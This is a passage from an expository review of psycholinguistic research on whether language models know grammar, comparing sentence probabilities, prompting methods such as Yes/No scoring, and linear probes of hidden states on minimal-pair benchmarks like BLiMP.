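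Only the last term concerns grammar, and it is always positive. If the two strings share a message, the bracket is zero and the grammatical string must score higher. If their messages differ, the ungrammatical string scores higher whenever its message is more probable by a factor of more than K ÷ ε. For example, "He went to the store herself" may score higher than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people seldom write about Cordelia. A model that scores the sentences this way could still have learned the agreement rule for "herself".

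Hu and colleagues therefore require that the ungrammatical string in a minimal pair almost certainly be a failed attempt at the message of the grammatical one, and that it contain only one error. Their own example does not quite follow this definition. They count "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" as one of seven minimal pairs among the moon strings because the two differ by one edit. But someone who writes "The moon emerge" most likely means one moon, so this pair fails the first requirement.

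The derivation also needs the error rate to be roughly the same for all messages. Hu and colleagues mention that a sentence with three nested clauses may be an exception, since people are more likely to get it wrong. Agreement after a plural attractor, as in "The key to the cabinets are", is another likely exception. If writers often make this error, a model that predicts text well should give the string a fairly high probability. A small difference in probability can therefore mean that people often break the rule, even if the rule is strict and the model has learned it.

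### Tests within pairs

Hu and colleagues tested the framework on about 280,000 sentence pairs from existing collections in English and Chinese. For each language, they scored complete sentences with a small GPT-2 and a larger Llama 3, which had 70 billion parameters for English and 8 billion for Chinese.

They first predicted that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should be correlated, because both depend on the message. If probability depended only on grammaticality, all ungrammatical sentences would have about the same probability. The correlation was strong in both languages and for all the models. It held for SyntaxGym, whose designers avoided implausible sentences, and for a collection of deliberately implausible sentences.

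The correlation should be weaker when the two sentences differ more in meaning. The researchers tested this by measuring the distance between the two sentences' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model computes so that sentences with similar meanings have similar lists. They sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by this distance, and the correlation generally fell as the distance grew.

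These results fit the framework but are not strong evidence for it. The two sentences in a pair share most of their words and are usually the same length, so almost any language model would give them correlated scores. Even a model that used only word frequencies, and no information about messages, would give the same score to two sentences that differ only in word order. Pairs whose embeddings are further apart also tend to share fewer words, which could weaken the correlation even if meaning had no effect.

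The second prediction is more informative because it involves people. Hu and colleagues assume that a sentence's acceptability depends on how plausible its message is and how many errors it contains:

Acceptability(s) ≈ a × log P(m) + b × d × log(ε ÷ K)

The weights a and b are positive, and log(ε ÷ K) is negative, so errors lower acceptability. In a matched pair, the first term cancels, leaving only the penalty for the error. The difference in log probability depends on the same penalty, so the differences in acceptability and log probability should rise and fall together.

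The English ratings covered 1,883 sentence pairs from articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, and the Chinese ratings covered 213 pairs based on a syntax textbook. Participants had rated each sentence by itself on a seven-point scale. Some pairs were badly matched. For example, one contained "The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck", followed by a remark about bruising, and "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The researchers removed the quarter of pairs that differed most in spelling.

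In both languages, the difference between the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences in a pair correlated with the difference between their human ratings. People did not see the sentences in pairs when they rated them, so this result partly answers the complaint about unequal standards.

The framework also predicts a weaker correlation for pairs with less similar meanings. The English data showed this pattern, but the Chinese data showed no clear sign of it. Hu and colleagues suggest that the English pairs covered a wider range of distances in meaning, that Chinese speakers' ratings may depend on somewhat different factors, and that the Chinese embeddings may measure meaning less well. Small numbers may also explain the result, since dividing what remained of the 213 pairs into ten groups would leave about 16 pairs in each, too few for a stable correlation. Many of those pairs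 also share a sentence, because the researchers combined every good sentence in a textbook group with every bad one. The Chinese result therefore neither supports the prediction nor counts much against it.

Hu and colleagues use the framework to question the low scores that Vázquez Martínez and colleagues found on sentences from linguistics articles. If the sentences in a pair have different messages, a model can fail for reasons unrelated to grammar. Poor matching can also help a model when the ungrammatical sentence has the less probable message, so its effect on the total score depends on the pairs.

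### Why unpaired sentences overlap

When researchers pool sentences with many different messages, the bracketed term in the subtraction no longer cancels. To see how much this matters, suppose that every ungrammatical sentence contains one error, that the error always adds 10 bits of surprisal, and that the surprisals of the messages follow a bell curve with the same average for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On matched pairs, this model would always give the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

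| Standard deviation of message surprisal | AUC, unpaired sentences | Accuracy of the best threshold | Accuracy on matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 0.92 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 bits | 0.76 | 69% | 100% |
| 20 bits | 0.64 | 60% | 100% |
| 40 bits | 0.57 | 55% | 100% |

A standard deviation of 20 bits is not extreme, since two or three extra words can easily add that much surprisal. It happens to give an accuracy of 60%, which is what Leivada and colleagues found with their best threshold. The GPT-3 models may still have learned the rules imperfectly, but an accuracy of 60% is not evidence that they did.

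Hu and colleagues tested real models on sentences pooled from several English collections, including one of 8,551 unpaired sentences. They scored each sentence by its summed log probability and by four corrected measures, including the mean log probability and SLOR. The AUC for separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences never exceeded 0.75, although the same models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability in about 80% of pairs. The mean and SLOR did best because they remove some of the variation unrelated to grammar. Wang and colleagues found that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences overlapped similarly in newer models, including Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3.

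Language models write almost entirely grammatical text despite this overlap. Hu and colleagues call this counterintuitive and compare it with results in learning theory, which show that it can be possible to produce sentences of an unknown language even when it is impossible to identify the language. Their formula suggests a simpler explanation. With an error rate of 1/128, fewer than one sentence in a hundred would contain an error, so a model that writes by sampling would rarely produce one. But a particular sentence with a common error can still be more probable than a particular grammatical sentence about something unusual. A test set puts such sentences side by side, which rarely happens in ordinary writing.

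This account also makes the results of *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* less surprising. Hardly anyone wants to express the message of a semantically odd sentence, so the sentence can have as much surprisal as an ungrammatical one. The test shows that we can't tell from high surprisal what is wrong with a sentence. It leaves open whether a model has learned the rule that the ungrammatical sentences break.

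The two sides also disagree about what makes a comparison between models and people fair. Leivada and colleagues want both to do the same task, while Hu and colleagues want each to do a task that suits them. The right choice depends on the claim. Matched pairs are a reasonable test of the weaker claim that a model's predictions reflect a grammatical rule. To test whether a model judges sentences the way people do, it should have to judge them one at a time, and its raw probabilities do this badly.

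### Applying the framework to word order

Hu and colleagues do not work out what their framework implies for reordered sentences, so the analysis below applies their definitions to examples from earlier experiments.

When both orders are acceptable, neither contains an error. "Kim gave up the habit" and "Kim gave the habit up" count as two messages, because a message includes the choice of wording. The term log(K ÷ ε) drops out, and the difference in probability is simply

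log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

If both orders describe the same event, this difference measures how much more often people choose one wording than the other. A preference of any size does not make the rarer wording ungrammatical. For example, Guo, Wu and Yiu found large differences for "donate". "She donated the library the books" could be an error or a correct but extremely rare wording, and the formula can give it the same probability in either case. A linguist has to decide which it is on other grounds, as with the German orders that speakers practically never use.

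For a scrambled sentence, the first problem is counting the errors. "Which is John fixing bikes?" differs from "Which bikes is John fixing?" only in the position of "bikes", but the number of errors depends on what a single error can do:

| What counts as one error | Errors needed | Difference at 10 bits per error |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one word any distance | 1 | 10 bits |
| Adding or leaving out a word | 2 | 20 bits |
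| Swapping two neighbouring words | 3 | 30 bits |
| Replacing one word with another | 4 | 40 bits |

Only the first row gives a minimal pair as Hu and colleagues define it, with exactly one error. In reality, the amount by which each error lowers the probability would also vary from row to row. Hu and colleagues remove badly matched pairs using edit distance, which counts insertions, deletions and substitutions, so moving a long phrase produces a large distance even though no word has changed. Their method is therefore likely to remove some reorderings whose meanings match well.

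A complete reversal is even harder to interpret. Turning "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" back into Chomsky's original sentence takes several moves, and a reader who had never seen the original might not be able to reconstruct it. If readers can't recover the message, the two strings are not a matched pair, even though they contain the same words. The reversed sentences in the 2025 test may have the same problem, depending on how much of each sentence was reordered.

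The second problem is that the ungrammatical order may be closer to some other sentence than to its partner. "Which is John fixing bikes?" is one word away from "Why is John fixing bikes?" If people are more likely to write "which" instead of "why" than to misplace "bikes", most of the ungrammatical string's probability comes from the "why" question. The difference in probability then partly reflects the difference in meaning between asking which bikes John is fixing and asking why he is fixing them.

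Several of the reorderings from earlier experiments have a similar weakness:

| Acceptable | Unacceptable | A correct sentence close to the unacceptable one |
|---|---|---|
| It's herself who Karen criticized. | It's herself who criticized Karen. | It's Susan who criticized Karen. |
| No authors that the security guards like have ever been famous. | The authors that no security guards like have ever been famous. | The authors that no security guards like have been famous. |
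| Should Monica ever grin? | Monica should ever grin. | Monica should never grin. |

In the first row, Karen criticizes someone in the first sentence but is criticized in the last. In the second row, the acceptable sentence denies that certain authors have been famous, while the nearby correct one says that other authors have. In the third row, a question becomes an instruction. These differences in message could help explain why GPT-2 preferred the acceptable sentence in only 37% of the pairs like the one about Karen, so that score does not show that GPT-2 had failed to learn where "herself" can go.

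The German experiment controlled word order better, because every comparison kept the nouns in the same positions. But a clause with a doubled case can still be a failed attempt at more than one message. "Der Soldat der Offizier den Brief geschickt hat" becomes correct if either the officer or the soldier is put in the dative, which makes the other one the sender of the letter. The formula adds the probabilities of producing the faulty clause from each message.

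This could have affected the LSTM's results for rare orders. For example, if an acceptable clause has the order accusative, nominative, dative, changing its accusative to a nominative produces a faulty clause with two nominatives and a dative. This faulty clause is also one case away from the more common order nominative, accusative, dative. If the gap in probability between the common and rare orders is larger than the drop caused by one error, the faulty clause will be more probable than the acceptable one, even in a model that has learned that each case may occur only once. This may partly explain the LSTM's AUC of 0.15 on doubled nominatives in these clauses.

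A researcher can check a reordered pair by listing all the correct sentences that are one plausible slip away from the unacceptable one. If the acceptable sentence in the pair is the only natural candidate, the difference in probability is evidence about grammaticality. If there are others, pairing the unacceptable sentence with each of them would show whether the result depends on the choice of partner.

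### What remains unsettled

The framework depends on two sentences having the same message, but there is no good way to measure this. Ideally, Hu and colleagues would find the correct sentence closest to each ungrammatical one and compare its meaning with that of the grammatical partner. This was impractical for hundreds of thousands of pairs, so they compared the embeddings of the two original sentences. But the embedding of an ungrammatical sentence does not identify what its writer meant. Reorderings carry a further risk, because if the embeddings depend more on which words occur than on their order, "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" will appear to have the same message.

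Even a simple agreement pair can leave the intended message unclear. In the slides, Futrell compares "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" with "The key to the cabinets are rusty", and GPT-2 gave the first 3.25 times the probability of the second. The second could be a failed attempt at the first, with an "s" missing from "keys", or at "The key to the cabinets is rusty", with the wrong verb. In the latter case, the two sentences Futrell compares are about different numbers of keys, so the factor of 3.25 partly reflects how often people talk about one key rather than several.

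The framework also assumes that an error lowers a sentence's log probability by the same amount whatever the message. Li and Kim point out that it is still largely unclear whether and how plausibility and similar factors interact with grammaticality, even within minimal pairs. If an error lowers log probability less in an implausible sentence, then using the same implausible words in both sentences does not remove the influence of plausibility. The correlations within pairs do not settle this, because they would be high whether or not the size of the drop varied.

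Without an independent measure of the message, failures are also hard to interpret. The models chose wrongly in about 20% of the pairs. Presumably, some of these errors occurred because the models had not learned the relevant rule, and others because the two sentences had different messages. A researcher who looked for a mismatch only after a model had failed could explain away almost any failure. Researchers should therefore judge how well the messages in each pair match before seeing the scores, and apply the same standard to the pairs the model gets right.

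The reply also doesn't settle Katzir's main claim. Hu and colleagues' account of how text is produced separates message from grammaticality, but a model could reproduce the resulting probabilities without separating the two. Matched pairs can show that a rule affects a model's predictions, but not whether the model represents grammaticality as distinct from likelihood. Wang and colleagues therefore examined the model's internal states.

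## Asking the model or reading its internal states instead

Instead of comparing sentence probabilities, researchers can test a model's grammatical knowledge by asking it which sentences are acceptable, or by fitting a simple classifier to the numbers it computes while processing them. Both methods can judge sentences one at a time, a task for which raw probabilities work poorly.

### Why questions can understate what a model knows

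To answer a question about grammar, a model has to distinguish good sentences from bad ones, understand the question, and report the distinction in words. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, treat this reporting as a separate ability, which they call metalinguistic judgment. A word probe compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", while a prompt includes that phrase in a question about what word is most likely to come next. A model that reported perfectly would give each verb the same probability with either method, but its training does not guarantee this.

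Hu and Levy tested three Flan-T5 models and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families on 735 sentence pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection, SyntaxGym. Some prompts asked whether a single sentence was a good sentence of English, and others showed both sentences and asked for the better one. Whole-sentence probability nearly always gave the best results. The models that scored above chance did better when they saw both sentences than when they judged each alone. Across all the tasks, the models' answers agreed less with the probabilities when the prompt was less like plain next-word prediction.

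A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a rule, both for Katzir's question about the little duck and for the near-chance answers Leivada and colleagues collected. Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's sentence probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, by analogy with a person who knows a rule but slips when speaking. Katzir rejects this distinction for language models, because extra time does not help a model recover from a mistake as it helps a person. The analogy also overstates how reliable probabilities are, since they too can fail to reveal grammatical knowledge, as the pairs with "No students" and "Most students" showed.

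Part of the gap in the single-sentence test comes from how Hu and Levy scored it. The probability method only had to rank the two sentences of a pair correctly. The question method had to make "Yes" more probable than "No" for the good sentence and less probable than "No" for the bad one. A model that tends to answer "Yes" would fail half of these judgments even if it always gave "Yes" a lower probability for the bad sentence than for the good one.

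### Scoring templates and "Yes" against "No"

Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, avoid this problem. They ask about each sentence separately and compare the two results:

Yes score = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

Suppose a model gives "Yes" 60% and "No" 20% for the good sentence, and 50% and 30% for the bad one. It answers "Yes" both times, but the good sentence scores 0.75 and the bad one 0.625, so the model passes.

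Their other successful method asks no question. It places the sentence in a template, such as "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable", and computes the log probability of the complete text. If t is the template and s the sentence that follows it, the chain rule gives

log P(ts) = log P(t) + log P(s | t)

The first term is the same for both sentences, so the method compares their probabilities after a statement that the sentence is acceptable. In Hu and colleagues' framework, this statement should make errors less likely, which widens the probability gap between two sentences with the same message.

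Ide and colleagues compared nine methods, using six models for English and six for Chinese. The English pairs came from BLiMP and the Chinese pairs from CLiMP, a similar set of 16,000. The table gives average accuracy for five of the methods, with the range across models in brackets.

| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log probability | 80.3% (77.1–82.5) | 84.4% (80.4–86.8) |
| Summed log probability in a template | 83.2% (80.1–84.4) | 86.2% (82.9–87.9) |
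| "Yes" against "No" | 84.4% (73.6–89.0) | 80.7% (76.3–87.2) |
| Choosing sentence A or B | 79.9% (76.5–82.5) | 74.2% (68.0–80.9) |
| Template containing both sentences | 65.9% (58.5–72.1) | 63.5% (58.2–68.2) |

The template improved on the plain score for every model in both languages, though often only slightly. Yes/No scoring was best for five of the six models in English, but in Chinese it beat the plain score for only one. Hu and Levy's result therefore depends partly on how the researcher questions the model, though questioning it well does not always beat plain probability.

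Some methods were more sensitive to wording than others. Ide and colleagues wrote five versions of each prompt and template. In English, the standard deviation across versions was at most 1.0 point for the single-sentence template, but up to 3.2 for Yes/No scoring and up to 4.3 for the choice between A and B. Some models also favoured one letter; Llama-3-Instruct chose A in 72.8% of the Chinese pairs, although the researchers had assigned the letters at random.

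Unlike any sum of log probabilities, Yes/No scoring covers only the answer, so its accuracy hardly depended on which sentence had more tokens. The template method keeps the usual bias against longer sentences. For most models, Yes/No scoring was better on subject-verb agreement and binding, while the template method was better on ellipsis and quantifiers. With a vote over five predictions, three from Yes/No scoring and two from the template method, Qwen2 reached 90.2% on BLiMP, 1.6 points above the accuracy of individual people.

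### Pairs with the same words

Neither method solved the problem of word order. Ide and colleagues separated out the BLiMP sets whose two sentences contain the same words, ignoring capitalization. CLiMP has no such sets, so these results are for English only.

| | Same words, different order | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average over models and methods | 71.6% | 87.9% |
| Qwen2 with Yes/No scoring | 79.6% | 91.3% |
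| People | 83.1% | 89.7% |

The pairs with the same words are harder for people too, but the gap is much larger for the models. Length and overall word frequency can't explain the gap, because both are equal within these pairs. Ide and colleagues suggest that transformers may be insensitive to word order in general.

That explanation seems too broad, since Turkish and Romanian models did almost perfectly on some other word-order rules. BLiMP's reorderings include many island violations, which are hard for reasons beyond word order, and some of the unacceptable sentences closely resemble a different correct sentence. The low average may be due more to these particular sets than to reordering itself.

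### Commercial models without sentence probabilities

Some commercial interfaces may return probabilities only for tokens the model writes in reply. Those probabilities are enough to score a Yes/No answer, but not a sentence the researcher supplies.

In 2023, OpenAI removed access to the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper. Hu and Levy had already left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI then provided no token probabilities for its chat models. Oba and Sugawara (2026), in *CxMP*, also had no direct access to GPT-5's probabilities. Since companies can change what an interface returns, a study of a commercial model should record what was available on the date of the test.

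CxMP tests how models interpret grammatical constructions rather than whether they judge sentences acceptable. For example, after "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", the model should choose the statement that helping Emma is more difficult over the statement that helping Lisa is. For open models, Oba and Sugawara compared the mean log probability of the text with each continuation. For GPT-5, they presented the two versions as options A and B in random order and asked which was more likely. GPT-5 interpreted most of the nine constructions correctly, while open models with 70 billion parameters failed on some.

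This comparison mixes two measures. Choosing between A and B was one of the weaker methods in the study by Ide and colleagues, so it may understate GPT-5's ability. But a version of GPT-5 wrote the test sentences, which may have made them easier for GPT-5.

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. *Linguistically-Informed Evaluation of LLMs on Acceptability Judgments in a Forced-Choice Paradigm* (Liu and Reiter, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 1,184 sentence pairs based on articles in *Linguistic Inquiry*, asking each model about each pair 50 times. People chose the intended sentence about 93% of the time, and most of the models did so more often. Every model did worst on binding. The three prompts, which varied the model's assigned role and the length of the instructions, made little difference overall.

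The share of answers is an estimate of how often the model chooses a sentence, not of the sentence's probability. It also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the most probable tokens dominate when a model writes. Liu and Reiter set it to 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. An answer with a probability of 60% would then appear about 69% of the time:

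0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.69

This may help explain why several models gave nearly the same answer every time on sentences that divided people. Claude had high accuracy, but its pattern of results was the least similar to people's.

Another concern is that, as Li and Kim note, training text may include linguistics papers, among them the BLiMP paper. A chatbot trained on an article that marks a sentence as unacceptable with an asterisk could repeat the linguist's judgment. Testing new sentences of the same type would reduce this risk.

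### Classifying sentences by the model's internal states

At each token, a language model computes a long list of numbers called a hidden state, which it uses to predict the next token. A classifier that researchers fit to these states is called a probe (unlike a word probe, it does not compare word probabilities). Li and Kim used a particularly simple kind, the mass-mean probe:

1. Run labelled good and bad sentences through the model and record the hidden state of the last layer at the final punctuation mark.
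2. Subtract the average state for that punctuation mark, so that the probe cannot simply separate full stops from question marks.
3. Average the states of the good sentences to get μ₁, and those of the bad sentences to get μ₀.
4. Subtract to get the direction from bad to good, θ = μ₁ − μ₀.
5. For a new sentence with state x, multiply each number in θ by the matching number in x and add up the products. A positive total means "grammatical" and a negative one "ungrammatical".

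Suppose a state has only two numbers. If the good sentences average (1, −1) and the bad ones (−1, 1), then θ is (2, −2). A new sentence with the state (0.5, 0.2) has a score of 2 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the probe labels it grammatical. One with the state (−0.5, 0.4) has a score of −1.8 and is labeled ungrammatical. To judge a pair, the researcher picks the sentence with the higher score as the grammatical one.

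Li and Kim fitted probes to 1,600 sentences at a time, drawn from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, and tested them on BLiMP in 25 models. On pairs, the probe ranged from 13.4 points less accurate than sentence probability to 6.9 points more accurate. The large deficits were in the smaller models, and the probe improved relative to sentence probability as model size increased. Which method was better also depended on the area of grammar.

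Judging single sentences was harder. In the five models with the strongest results, successful English probes averaged only 66.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A probe counted as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to randomly shuffled labels, and by at least five points. In the first experiment, probes succeeded on 13.4% of BLiMP sets in the smallest model and up to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B.

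Li and Kim also fitted probes to the states at the critical word and at the word just before it. These probes detected the violation at the critical word but not before it. We would expect this from a signal about grammar, since the two sentences do not yet differ in grammaticality at the earlier word.

### Separating grammaticality from probability

The good sentences in a test usually have higher probabilities than the bad ones, so a probe might learn to detect probability instead of grammaticality. Li and Kim tested this by reversing the usual relation in the probe's training data, taking good sentences from the least probable 20% and bad ones from the most probable 20%. A probe that relied on probability would learn to associate low probability with good sentences, and would then fail on ordinary test sentences.

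Accuracy changed little compared with ordinary fitting. No model lost more than 3.2 points, and some gained as much as 6.1. This is good evidence that the probe does not simply measure the total probability of a sentence. The probe might still react to a single very unexpected word, because a sentence can contain one and still be more probable overall than a long sentence on an unusual topic.

Li and Kim also tested whether plausibility affected the probes. Probes fitted to plausible sentences lost only about one point on average when the test sentences were implausible. Probes fitted to one grammatical contrast succeeded on 55.9% of tests with grammatical contrasts, but on only 11.2% of tests with non-grammatical contrasts, such as true versus false statements. The probes therefore respond somewhat to other properties, but much more strongly to grammar.

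### A probe trained on damaged sentences

A probe fitted to linguists' examples needs human labels. Wang and colleagues avoided needing them for training by taking 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaging a copy of each. A program inserted random words, deleted words or shuffled five neighbouring words. About 6% of the damaged sentences remained acceptable, according to a check by Claude Opus 4.6. Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to separate the originals from the damaged copies and tested it on sentences that linguists had labelled.

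The table gives approximate ranges across six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. CoLA is a collection of single sentences, about 70% of which are acceptable.

| Test | Measure | Sentence probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, in pairs | Accuracy | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, unpaired | AUC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | AUC | 0.64–0.69 | 0.75–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, unpaired | AUC | 0.52–0.54 | 0.58–0.69 |

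The improvement on single sentences matters most, because Leivada and colleagues found probability inadequate for judging them. At an AUC of 0.8, an unacceptable sentence still outscores an acceptable one in a fifth of random comparisons. The probes also did better than prompts that gave the model a few examples and asked for a yes-or-no judgment, although the smallest models may not have been able to follow such prompts.

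The probe's advantage on pairs is less certain. Wang and colleagues compared the probe with mean log probability, which scored two to three points below summed log probability for every English model in the study by Ide and colleagues. The probe's one-point lead in OLMo-3-7B might disappear if it were compared with the sum instead.

The probe was more accurate than probability in some areas of BLiMP but not in all. Averaged over the six models, accuracy on islands rose from about 69% with probability to 76% with the probe, and accuracy on polarity items rose from 70% to 88%. But on ellipsis the probe was less accurate than probability in every model, averaging 75% against 85%. Some ellipsis pairs differ only in the position of an adjective, as in "one big museum" with "big" moved to the end. Training on shuffled sentences evidently did not teach the probe to detect every kind of bad word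 order.

The English-trained probe also worked to some extent in six other languages. On single sentences, it matched or beat probability in all six for the four models Wang and colleagues tested. On Dutch pairs, however, probability was more accurate for every model (75–86%, against 69–84% for the probe). Well-matched pairs already remove much of the unrelated variation in probability, so a probe has less to improve on.

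Probability also separated plausible sentences from implausible ones better than the probe did, which counts in the probe's favour because both sentences in those pairs are grammatical. On BLiMP, the rank correlation between probe scores and log probabilities was only 0.23 to 0.31. These results weigh against Katzir's view that language models have no distinction at all between likely and grammatical. They are weaker evidence that models use this distinction as people do.

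### Signals a model may not use

A probe can succeed because of what it learned from its training examples, which makes it hard to tell what the language model itself knows. Ide and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer minimal pairs. The mass-mean probe limits the problem because it has only one direction, set by two averages. Both probe studies limited it further by testing on types of violation absent from the training examples.

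Hidden states contain a lot of information, so even an accurate probe may find some that the model does not use in its predictions. Wang and colleagues could detect grammaticality from small random selections of the numbers in these states, which shows that the information is easy to find but not that the model uses it to choose the next word. Li and Kim likewise have not established how a model places a sentence on one side of the boundary, or whether this depends on the model's analysis of the sentence's structure.

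To test whether the model uses the signal, a researcher could shift the hidden states along θ while the model processes a sentence, and measure whether the probabilities of grammatical and ungrammatical continuations change. Evidence that the model uses the signal would require a larger effect on grammatical choices than on unrelated ones, since a large enough change to the states could disrupt any prediction. For reordered sentences, the researcher could make the shift before the critical word and measure whether the difference between the two whole-sentence scores changes.
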